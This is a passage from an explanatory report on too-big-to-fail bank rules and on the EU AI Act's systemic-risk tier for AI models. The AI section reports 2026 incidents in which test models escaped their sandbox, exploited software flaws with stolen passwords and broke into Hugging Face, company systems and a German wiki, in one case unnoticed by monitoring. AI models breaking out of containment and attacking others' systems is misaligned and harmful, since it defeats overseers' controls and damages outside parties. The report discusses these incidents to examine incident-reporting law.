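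The result doesn't directly apply to G-SIBs. The largest banks, such as JPMorgan, were left out of the comparison because no bank in another district was similar enough to match them. The biggest top bank with a match had just under $100 billion of assets. Examiners may achieve less at a bank with a thousand subsidiaries, or one with enough influence to resist them. The study also can't show which of the examiners' activities helped. The biggest bank in a small district may be safer because it has loyal customers or weak competitors, although the matching allowed for its share of local deposits. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks.

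Hirtle and colleagues cite studies that used a different method and found consistent results. After supervisory offices closed, nearby banks took more risk and earned less. It's reasonable to conclude that close supervision makes mid-sized and fairly large banks safer without slowing their growth much, but applying this conclusion to the very largest banks is an extrapolation.

The evidence on the whole package of reforms is broader but less exact. The FSB found that systemic banks' capital ratios rose more than other banks' and that their profitability fell relative to other banks. They lost some market share at home, but lending did not shrink as a share of G-SIBs' assets relative to the rest of the banking system. The FSB estimated that the reforms had a net benefit to society but warned that it couldn't attribute every change to them, because other rules and very low interest rates arrived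 at the same time.

### Whether lenders still expect a rescue

If the regime works, lenders should no longer count on the state to repay them, and should charge large banks accordingly. Researchers can look for this in bond prices, but a bond's price reflects both the chance that the bank will fail and the chance that the state will rescue it if it does.

An invented example shows how easily the two are confused. A small bank and a large bank are equally likely to fail, and a lender to either would lose $60 on a $100 bond if it failed without a rescue. Lenders think the state would probably rescue the large bank, but nobody expects it to rescue the small one.

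| Period | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of rescue for the large bank | Expected yearly loss, small bank | Expected yearly loss, large bank | Large bank's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0.1% | 95% | 6 cents | 0.3 cents | 5.7 cents |
| During it | 2% | 95% | $1.20 | 6 cents | $1.14 |
| Afterwards | 0.2% | 87% | 12 cents | 1.6 cents | 10.4 cents |

The large bank's advantage grows twentyfold in the crisis even though the chance of a rescue doesn't change. Afterwards, the advantage is still larger than before the crisis, even though lenders have become less confident of a rescue.

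GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) estimated large banks' borrowing advantage. It compared how much more than the US government bank holding companies of different sizes paid in interest on their bonds, using 42 statistical models that allowed for credit risk and other differences. The models estimated that in 2008 a company with $1 trillion of assets paid between 17 and 630 basis points less than a similar one with $10 billion, a saving of $17 million to $630 million a year on $10 billion of bonds. By 2013 the estimates ranged from 196 basis points less to 63 more, and in 30 of the 42 models the larger company paid more.

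So the advantage had shrunk or even reversed, but the range of estimates is wide, and much of it depends on how GAO measured size. When GAO used total assets, the larger company paid more in 2013. When it used only whether a company had passed $50 billion, the larger one paid at least 161 basis points less. GAO also estimated what would have happened in 2013 if banks had been as risky as in 2008, and in most models the larger company then had the advantage again. The regime had made rescues seem less relevant, partly by making banks safer, but investors had not stopped expecting them.

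The FSB reached a similar but less optimistic conclusion about systemic banks worldwide. Their funding advantage had fallen since the reforms began in 2012, but only to about its pre-crisis level or somewhat above it. The FSB cautioned that the pre-crisis level may be a poor benchmark because markets had underestimated banks' risks.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tried to isolate the probability of a government rescue for six large US banks from 2001 to 2023. In such models, shareholders lose their money when a bank becomes insolvent, but creditors lose only if the government doesn't step in. Share and option prices therefore indicate how likely insolvency is, and debt prices, given that likelihood, indicate how much creditors expect to lose. Before 2008, prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let creditors take losses.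 That chance then rose to around 10 percent and later to as much as 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025).

The study also found that large banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the crisis, for a given risk of insolvency. This is consistent with the smaller change in the chance of a rescue, because creditors bear losses only when there is no rescue. If the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13 percent, their expected loss rises by 160 percent. These figures also mean that investors still put the average chance of a rescue at about 87 percent.

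*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) supports the direction of the change. The extra interest that large US banks pay over a safe rate rose by 34 basis points after 2010, and Falasconi uses a model to attribute 28 of those points to weaker expectations of a rescue.

These findings appear to conflict with the FSB's. The Financial Services Forum, the big US banks' trade association, objects that the FSB's conclusion is too broad to describe its members. The Forum has an interest in saying so, but it has a point about geography, since the FSB itself found, using one of its methods, that the implicit subsidy fell on average in the United States and Europe but not in other regions. The other possible explanation, given in the table, is that a funding advantage can stay high because banks seem riskier than before 2008. This fits the United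 States less well, because Falasconi found that large banks' chance of default, as estimated from option prices, had returned to its earlier level.

All these estimates share a weakness because nobody had yet seen what a government would do with a failing G-SIB under the new rules. Duffie's summary of an early version of the results, EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, left open whether governments would have the resolve to carry out a bail-in.

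### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two global banks and had been on the G-SIB list from the start. It had a resolution plan and bonds that could be converted into equity, and its supervisor, FINMA, had been worried about it for years. *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (Al Arabiya English, 2023) reported that FINMA gave the bank full marks for resolution planning in an assessment of the period just before its collapse. The bank also met its capital and liquidity requirements. But scandals and losses had damaged customers' trust, and when American banks began to fail in March 2023, customers withdrew money faster than Credit Suisse could raise it.

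On Sunday, March 19, the Swiss authorities announced that the country's other global bank, UBS, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs of extra cash, half of it guaranteed by the government, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after the first 5 billion. UBS gave up the guarantees that August without having used the loss cover. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, but holders of the bonds meant for a bail-in lost nothing. Credit Suisse's shareholders kept a little, more than the authorities had left Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders nine days earlier.

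FINMA had prepared a restructuring as an alternative. The authorities chose the sale because it was the fastest way to calm the situation and carried less risk, according to FINMA (2023). BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quoted finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter as saying that a global systemic bank "cannot simply be wound up" because, although the law allowed it, the economic damage would be considerable.

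A bail-in was also not well suited to Credit Suisse's failure. The bank already met its capital requirements but was short of cash and had lost customers' trust, so more capital would not necessarily have stopped the withdrawals. FINMA has since concluded that resolution plans must cover faster runs and a wider range of crises.

Critics argue that the authorities had the tools but lost their nerve. The FSB's review that autumn partly supported them, finding that Switzerland could have resolved the bank under the international framework. BusinessLIVE took the review as a defence of the Swiss decision, while finews.asia's *FSB* report stressed that alternatives had existed. Switzerland's Expert Group on Banking Stability accepted that the sale had quickly resolved a precarious situation but thought it had raised questions about whether the too-big-to-fail regime was viable. Two years earlier,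 Hellwig's *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (2021) had warned that the regime still had gaps where a failing bank operated in several countries, needed funding during resolution or depended on politicians' willingness to act, all of which mattered in the Swiss case.

FINMA supervised Credit Suisse closely but did not get the bank to fix its risk management for good. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). It also raised the bank's capital requirements and restricted some of its business. By 2022 its staff were meeting the bank's leaders several times a month, and sometimes several times a week.

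FINMA blames its limited powers. Unlike American supervisors, for example, it can't impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement cases. CDBF's *FINMA's admission of helplessness*, a lawyer's commentary, takes a less generous view of FINMA's report. FINMA also says it will use its existing power to demand extra capital more systematically in future, which suggests it could have used that power more before. Wenger's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle?* (2025) reports that a parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's management but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger.

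The sale of Credit Suisse shows that making a bank cheaper to close doesn't necessarily make closure believable. One case can't settle how the next government will behave, and a restructuring might have gone badly. But even if a living will lowers the cost of winding up a bank, authorities will compare that cost with every other option, including a subsidised sale to a rival. In 2023 the Swiss had a rival, UBS, large enough to buy Credit Suisse. No other Swiss bank will be able to buy UBS if it fails, which is one reason the government has since sought stricter rules for it.

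## How strict bank rules are loosened between crises

Since Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, Switzerland has been trying to tighten its rules for UBS. Three large regional banks failed in the United States that spring, but by 2026 US regulators were proposing to cut the capital that banks must have. One explanation for the US proposal is that strict rules depend on public attention, which fades when no banks are failing.

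### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, called this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). When a crisis makes voters angry, a politician can win support by passing a strict law. Regulators then write the detailed rules hesitantly and enforce them weakly, and legislators eventually cut back the law itself.

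Strict bank rules tend to be loosened between crises because preventing a crisis helps almost everyone a little, while the cost of the rules falls on a small number of firms that lobby every year. Even groups that normally represent investors may side with the banks, since limiting systemic risk can reduce lending and jobs. Coffee therefore called the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* similarly argues that strict financial laws usually follow a scandal or crisis because most voters find the subject obscure the rest of the time.

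Coffee's sine curve predicts that rules will tighten soon after a crisis and loosen in calm years, with enforcement weakening before the law does. Rules that stayed strict through a long calm would be evidence against it, as would loosening that began while the public was still angry. But Coffee gave no equation or fixed length for the cycle, so a defender could always reply that the loosening is still to come.

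Loosening might also correct mistakes. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, traces the high cost of implementing the Dodd-Frank Act to the law's political origins. If laws written in a crisis are often bad, some later loosening is welcome. Both accounts predict loosening, so showing that it happened doesn't settle whether it made banks more dangerous.

### The 2018 Act and the tailoring rules

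Coffee (2018) wrote that US regulation had moved almost entirely toward looser rules since 2012. In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act with votes from both parties. Dodd-Frank had applied enhanced prudential standards to banks with at least $50 billion of assets, and the new law raised this threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply particular standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters argued that a regional lender had little in common with JPMorgan and shouldn't bear similar costs. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold.

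In 2019, regulators adopted "tailoring" rules that sorted large banks into four categories. Category I contains the American G-SIBs. Categories II and III contain other banks that are very large or have a lot of foreign business or other risky activities. Category IV, which has the lightest rules, contains most of the remaining banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The changes greatly eased requirements for banks well below the G-SIBs but did little for the G-SIBs themselves.

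SVB entered Category IV in 2021. After it failed, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, led a review of how the Fed had regulated and supervised it. The review found that without the 2019 changes, SVB would have faced stricter liquidity and capital rules, had to run its own stress tests, and entered the Fed's stress test sooner. Under the 2019 rules, its first Fed test was not due until 2024.

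The full liquidity rule requires a bank to have enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By the review's estimate, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022. The old capital rules would also have made SVB subtract from its capital the unrealised losses on bonds it might sell, but not the much larger losses, about $15 billion, on bonds it planned to keep until they matured.

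### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners had noticed many of SVB's problems. They criticised the bank's liquidity planning in 2021 and its board and risk management in 2022. By the bank's own measures, its interest-rate risk had exceeded internal limits on and off since 2017, but examiners didn't plan a formal finding on this until November 2022. Meanwhile, managers had changed the assumptions in their model so that the risk looked smaller. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

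The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and hadn't done enough to get it to fix the problems they did find. They were slow to act for several reasons. A new team took over when SVB passed $100 billion in assets, which delayed its ratings. Supervisors spent months preparing an enforcement agreement that they never delivered. The Fed's supervisory staff also shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

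Barr added a more contentious reason: "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision." Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considered such conclusions the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". They are hard to verify because a change in office culture leaves few documents, and staff who missed a failure have a reason to blame their instructions.

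### Looser rules or weak supervision

Critics objected to Barr's emphasis on the 2018 law. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepted that SVB's managers and supervisors had failed, but gave inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases as the third main cause. Rising rates explain why SVB got into trouble when it did, but not why it failed when most banks survived the same increases. The Fed's inspector general also examined the case, and the Fed's director of supervision wrote that the findings "reinforce the results of" Barr's review, as beSpacific reported.

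Supervision was probably the more immediate failure, because examiners knew about serious weaknesses and could have acted even under the looser rules. The old liquidity rule would not have saved the bank once the run began. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, far faster than a 30-day rule assumes. But a visible shortfall under that rule might have forced managers to act months earlier, when they still had time to raise capital.

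The two explanations also overlap. If Barr was right about the pressure on examiners, the same change in policy weakened both supervision and the rules. Coffee had predicted "tepid enforcement" as well as changes to the law.

### From a planned increase to a planned cut

The 2023 bank failures briefly helped supporters of strict rules. That July, regulators proposed raising capital requirements for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, by 9 percent according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The plan was only partly a response to the failures, because it was largely the American version of Basel III, an earlier international agreement. Banks opposed the plan, and regulators never finalized it.

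In March 2026, regulators proposed a much weaker version for only the largest banks, together with cuts elsewhere. A Fed staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, estimated the effect on the highest-quality capital that banks must have:

| Change | Categories I and II | Categories III and IV | Banks under $100 billion |
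|---|---|---|---|
| New Basel III rules | +1.4% | | |
| Smaller G-SIB surcharge | −3.8% | | |
| Lower risk weights on ordinary lending | | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Counting unrealised losses on some bonds | | +3.1% | |
| Stress-test changes | −2.4% | −2.2% | |
| Total | −4.8% | −5.2% | −7.8% |

The percentages are changes in each group's existing requirement. A bank that needed $100 billion of this capital would need $95.2 billion after a 4.8 percent cut.

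The table leaves out a change that regulators had already made to the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk. In November 2025, they eased the stricter version that applies to the largest banks, with effect from April 2026. RegReport's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025) says they wanted the ratio to be a backstop to the risk-based rules without discouraging low-risk business. A leverage ratio can discourage such business because it requires as much capital for government bonds as for risky loans of the same size.

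The order of the two changes matters. Suppose a bank has $2,000 billion of total assets and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 5 percent of total assets, or $100 billion, and the risk-based rule requires 11 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $110 billion, so the bank needs $110 billion to meet both. If regulators cut the risk-based requirement to 9.5 percent, or $95 billion, the bank still needs $100 billion because of the leverage ratio. But if they have already lowered the leverage ratio to 4 percent, or $80 billion, the bank needs only $95 billion. Lowering the leverage ratio first looks nearly harmless because the bank still needs $110 billion under the risk-based rule, but it increases the later reduction in required capital from $10 billion to $15 billion.

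With the leverage change included, G-SIBs' requirements for tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure, would fall by 6.0 percent, or $60 billion, according to *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026). A Fed official put the reduction for the whole industry at $20 billion to $21 billion, but that figure left out the leverage ratio and the stress tests, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

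### The agencies' reasons and Barr's dissent

The staff noted in their memo that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the 2008 crisis, adding over $1 trillion. Even the $60 billion cut is small by comparison. The staff also argued that high requirements for ordinary lending may have pushed mortgage business towards lenders that aren't banks. Some of the stress-test reductions avoid double-counting trading and operational risks that the new Basel rules would cover.

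The case for loosening the G-SIB surcharge starts from a real flaw: the second American score rises with inflation and economic growth. The Fed proposed to lower the score's fixed multipliers once and then adjust them every year for growth. It would also use averages instead of year-end figures for some indicators, and raise the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. These last two changes would give banks less reason to shrink at year-end to lower their scores. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the average surcharge at 2.7 percent before the changes and 2.3 percent after. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that difference would reduce required capital by $4 billion.

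The largest banks wanted the rules loosened further than the Fed proposed. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by the Financial Services Forum, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that the Fed's proposal would only partially correct for the effect of past economic growth on the surcharge.

Barr, by then an ordinary governor, cast the Fed board's only vote against the proposals. He supported the averages and the smaller steps, but not the cuts. The Fed had meant short-term wholesale funding to make up 20 percent of the largest banks' scores, but it made up about 30 percent. The staff wanted to reduce its weight to the intended level. Barr concluded instead that the banks depended on this unstable funding more than the Fed had expected. Relative to risk-weighted assets, their use of it grew from about 30 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2024.

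Barr has the better argument on this point. Adjusting for economic growth corrects the score, but giving short-term funding less weight when banks have come to rely on it more makes the score less sensitive to the known danger of short-term lenders pulling their money, as they did from Continental Illinois.

Barr also counted more than 20 places where the proposal was materially weaker than the Basel agreement. One of them concerns banks that use their own models to calculate trading risk. Under the agreement, a standard formula sets a floor, so a favourable model can't reduce a bank's capital requirement too far. The American proposal uses the formula as a ceiling instead. If the formula gives $10 billion, a bank whose model gives $12 billion would need only $10 billion, and a bank whose model gives $4 billion would need only $4 billion. Barr feared that other countries would copy this and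 start a "race to the bottom".

### Stress tests, examiners and thresholds

The Fed finalized its stress-test changes on September 30, 2026, again by six votes to one. It will invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). A bank whose projected losses call for a cushion of 2 percent one year and 4 percent the next would need 3 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) presented the changes as a way to make the test more open and the requirements less volatile. Outside comments could expose errors in the models, but the comment period could also give banks time to arrange their business around a scenario they have already seen.

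Supervision is getting lighter too. Barr says the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent. Since a change in November 2025, a large bank's holding company can receive one deficient rating out of three and still count as "well managed", a status it needs for some acquisitions and new activities. SVB's parent received one such rating in 2022. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency backed an overhaul of the separate ratings that examiners give banks of all sizes.

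These changes may matter as much as the capital cuts. Research on the Fed's regional districts, described earlier, found that extra supervisory hours made fairly large banks safer. Outsiders can't easily tell when examiners no longer have time to write some warnings, though they can measure a capital requirement to a tenth of a percentage point.

The thresholds between categories are likely to move as well. Bautzer's *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair, expected to revise them soon, and that banks hoped regulators would link them to economic growth. By December the Fed was considering adjusting the fixed dollar amounts in its own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Without such adjustments, inflation gradually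 brings smaller banks under rules meant for larger ones. A fixed threshold for training compute creates a similar problem, since more developers can afford to pass it as computing gets cheaper.

The Fed scheduled its vote on the final capital and surcharge rules for December 10, 2026.

### Switzerland tightens its rules for UBS

UBS's parent bank in Switzerland owns large foreign subsidiaries, which it paid for partly with shareholders' money and partly with borrowed money. Suppose the subsidiaries are worth $50 billion on its books and shareholders' capital backs 45 percent of this, or $22.5 billion. If the parent had to sell them for $20 billion in a crisis, it would lose $30 billion, and $7.5 billion of the loss would fall on capital that was protecting the rest of the bank. With 90 percent backing, it would have $45 billion of capital, enough to cover the whole loss.

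The government proposed 100 percent. UBS and its allies preferred to meet part of the requirement with Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, the kind FINMA wrote off at Credit Suisse.

| Version | Backing for foreign subsidiaries | Extra capital, by UBS's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | 45% shareholders' capital and 17% AT1 bonds | |
| Committee compromise | 50% shareholders' capital and up to 50% AT1 bonds | $13 billion, which could be AT1 bonds |
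| Council of States | 90% shareholders' capital | $16 billion |
| Government | 100% shareholders' capital | $20 billion |

The largest party in parliament backed a version of the softer plan in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *UBS Compromise Plan Gets Backing of Largest Swiss Party*, 2026), and a parliamentary committee later recommended the terms in the table (WealthBriefing, 2026). But on September 23 the Council of States, the upper house, chose 90 percent by 29 votes to 16 (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026).

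The lower house's economic committee endorsed the same figure in November by 13 votes to 12, with a large minority wanting 80 percent. It rejected full backing by 17 to 7. The whole lower house was due to vote in December. If it chooses a different figure, the bill will return to the upper house and the decision will slip into 2027, according to *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026).

UBS (2026) argues that full backing would insure against an unrealistic scenario and that existing rules already protect taxpayers. The bank has also discussed moving its headquarters abroad, perhaps by merging with a foreign bank. A small country has reason to take the threat seriously, although UBS's departure would also remove much of the risk the rules address.

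Switzerland is a partial counterexample to the sine curve. More than three years after the crisis, both the upper house and the lower house's committee have supported doubling the current requirement, despite determined opposition from UBS, the country's largest bank. Public attention may have lasted because the danger comes from one well-known bank that no other Swiss bank could rescue. The Social Democrats have also hinted that they might seek a referendum if parliament weakens the rules, an option American voters lack. Still, parliament has already moved away from 100 percent. The government's version would also start at 65 percent and rise by 5 percentage points a year (Family Wealth Report), which would give UBS years to seek changes.

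### Which banks gained from the loosening

The American record fits the sine curve fairly well. Congress loosened the law eight years after passing it, and the increase proposed after the 2023 failures gave way to a proposed cut within three years. Elections explain some of this, because the 2018 law and the 2026 proposals came under President Trump and the 2023 plan under President Biden. FSOC's guidance has also changed with the party in the White House. But the 2018 law needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so a change of party can't be the whole explanation.

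The first round of loosening favoured banks below the very largest, but the latest round reaches banks of every size. Under the March proposals, small banks would get the biggest percentage cut in capital requirements, while the largest banks would save the most money. Those proposals and the stress-test changes together would give banks in Categories III and IV a slightly larger cut than the G-SIBs, even though the Category III and IV banks would have to start counting the kind of unrealised losses that SVB could ignore.

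The G-SIBs would still face stricter rules than any other American banks, but the extra requirements that come with systemic importance would shrink. The average surcharge would fall by about a seventh, and the leverage ratio that regulators eased applied specifically to the largest banks.

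## The EU's systemic-risk tier for AI models

In 2026, US regulators proposed looser rules for systemic banks, while the European Union began to enforce rules for AI models that it classes as systemic. Under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider is a company that offers such a model in the EU under its own name. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all of these providers.

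The EU applies the systemic-risk label to individual models rather than companies, so a developer can have one model in the tier and another outside it.

### How a model enters the tier

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and takes effect through its reach or harm to the public. The full definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also requires a significant effect on the EU market. Any harm must be actual or reasonably foreseeable and able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for instance through products that other companies build on the model. A model that can break into widely used software might meet these conditions, but a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice would not.

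Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the deadline can fall before the model exists. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

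A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A provider might show, for example, that training went badly and produced a model far weaker than its rivals. Evidence that the model has few customers would probably not help. If the argument fails, the model stays in the tier.

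The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include test results and the model's access to tools. European Commission guidance also mentions scalability and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation therefore allows a model to enter the tier because many people depend on it, even if it isn't among the largest.

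The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but only with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the label, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. GE Capital lost its systemic label by selling much of its business, but an AI developer can't do the same with a model, because the amount of computing used to train it never falls.

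### A model near the line

Suppose a developer plans a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (150 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

The model is 10 percent below the threshold before counting fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the total includes both. Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated 3 trillion of the training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, rather than the six needed to train on it, so this adds 0.9 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning on another 600 billion tokens adds 0.54 × 10^24. This brings the total to 1.044 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

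Reducing the main training data from 10 trillion tokens to 9.5 trillion would bring total training compute just below 10^25 floating-point operations. The model would be almost as capable, and the developer would avoid the presumption of systemic risk. American banks that stop growing just short of a size threshold have a similar motive. The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold weakens this incentive, provided developers expect the Commission to use it.

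### The four added duties

Article 55 first requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. In an adversarial test, people or other programs try to make the model do something dangerous, such as help design a weapon.

Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing, releasing or using the model. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies. Finally, they must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

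According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, releasing a model's parameters for free doesn't remove these duties, although it can exempt less advanced models from some of the ordinary ones. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since a provider can't take back parameters once people have downloaded them.

Under the Act, a provider tests its own model, decides whether the model is safe enough and informs the AI Office. The provider doesn't need a licence before release. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

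### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the systemic-risk tier. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a recognised European standard must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with its legal duties.

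A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it will judge and manage risk. It then examines at least the four dangers named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fortune (2026) also lists these four among the Commission's enforcement concerns. For each danger, the signatory describes levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept.

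For instance, a developer could put a model that finds known software flaws at a lower level and one that can break into a well-defended network unaided at a higher level. The developer might accept the higher level only if it limits access to vetted customers. If tests show that a new model is at that level, the developer has to add the restriction, check that it works and reconsider the remaining risk. It may proceed only if it finds that risk acceptable.

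The signatory records its reasoning and test results in a Model Report. It sends both the framework and the report to the AI Office, as European Commission instructions for providers specify. Under the Code, signatories should generally have outside evaluators test the model too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. After release, the provider has to keep watching for new risks and update the report when its conclusions no longer hold.

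The Code also sets specific deadlines for the duty to report incidents without undue delay. An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

This process makes it harder for a developer to lower its standards after a disappointing test result, because the AI Office already has those standards on file. But each developer still writes its own standards. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to be able to verify test results and the amount of training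 compute.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but this made little difference to its position in the systemic-risk tier because that is the chapter that matters there. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It remained subject to the same four duties but had to justify its own way of meeting them. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

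### The July 2026 breach and the reporting duty

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the models had found previously unknown software flaws and exploited them with the help of stolen passwords.

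OpenAI also told the AI Office. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said both developers had informed them before the incidents became public.

The disclosures are encouraging, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report. But they are weak evidence that the reporting duty would make a company disclose an incident nobody else knew about. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, as the European small-business association DIGITAL SME notes, so OpenAI could not count on the breach staying secret.

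Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably means OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

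*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) instead concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The strongest fact supporting this view is that OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe. The duty to assess risks also covers those that "may stem from the development" of a model. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release.

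This breach was probably reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The case for reportability would have been much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. This gap matters because developers often test their most capable models for months before selling them, and the July incident showed that a model can harm outsiders during that time.

Even for released models, it isn't obvious which incidents count. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. A computer break-in that does little lasting damage might fit none of these, although the Code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

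Later, OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. But it filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

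Providers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The Next Web reported that outside researchers discovered the wiki incident, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. The Commission has at least tried to make reporting less risky. When it published a template for incident reports in November 2025, it said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

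### The timetable and the enforcement powers

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

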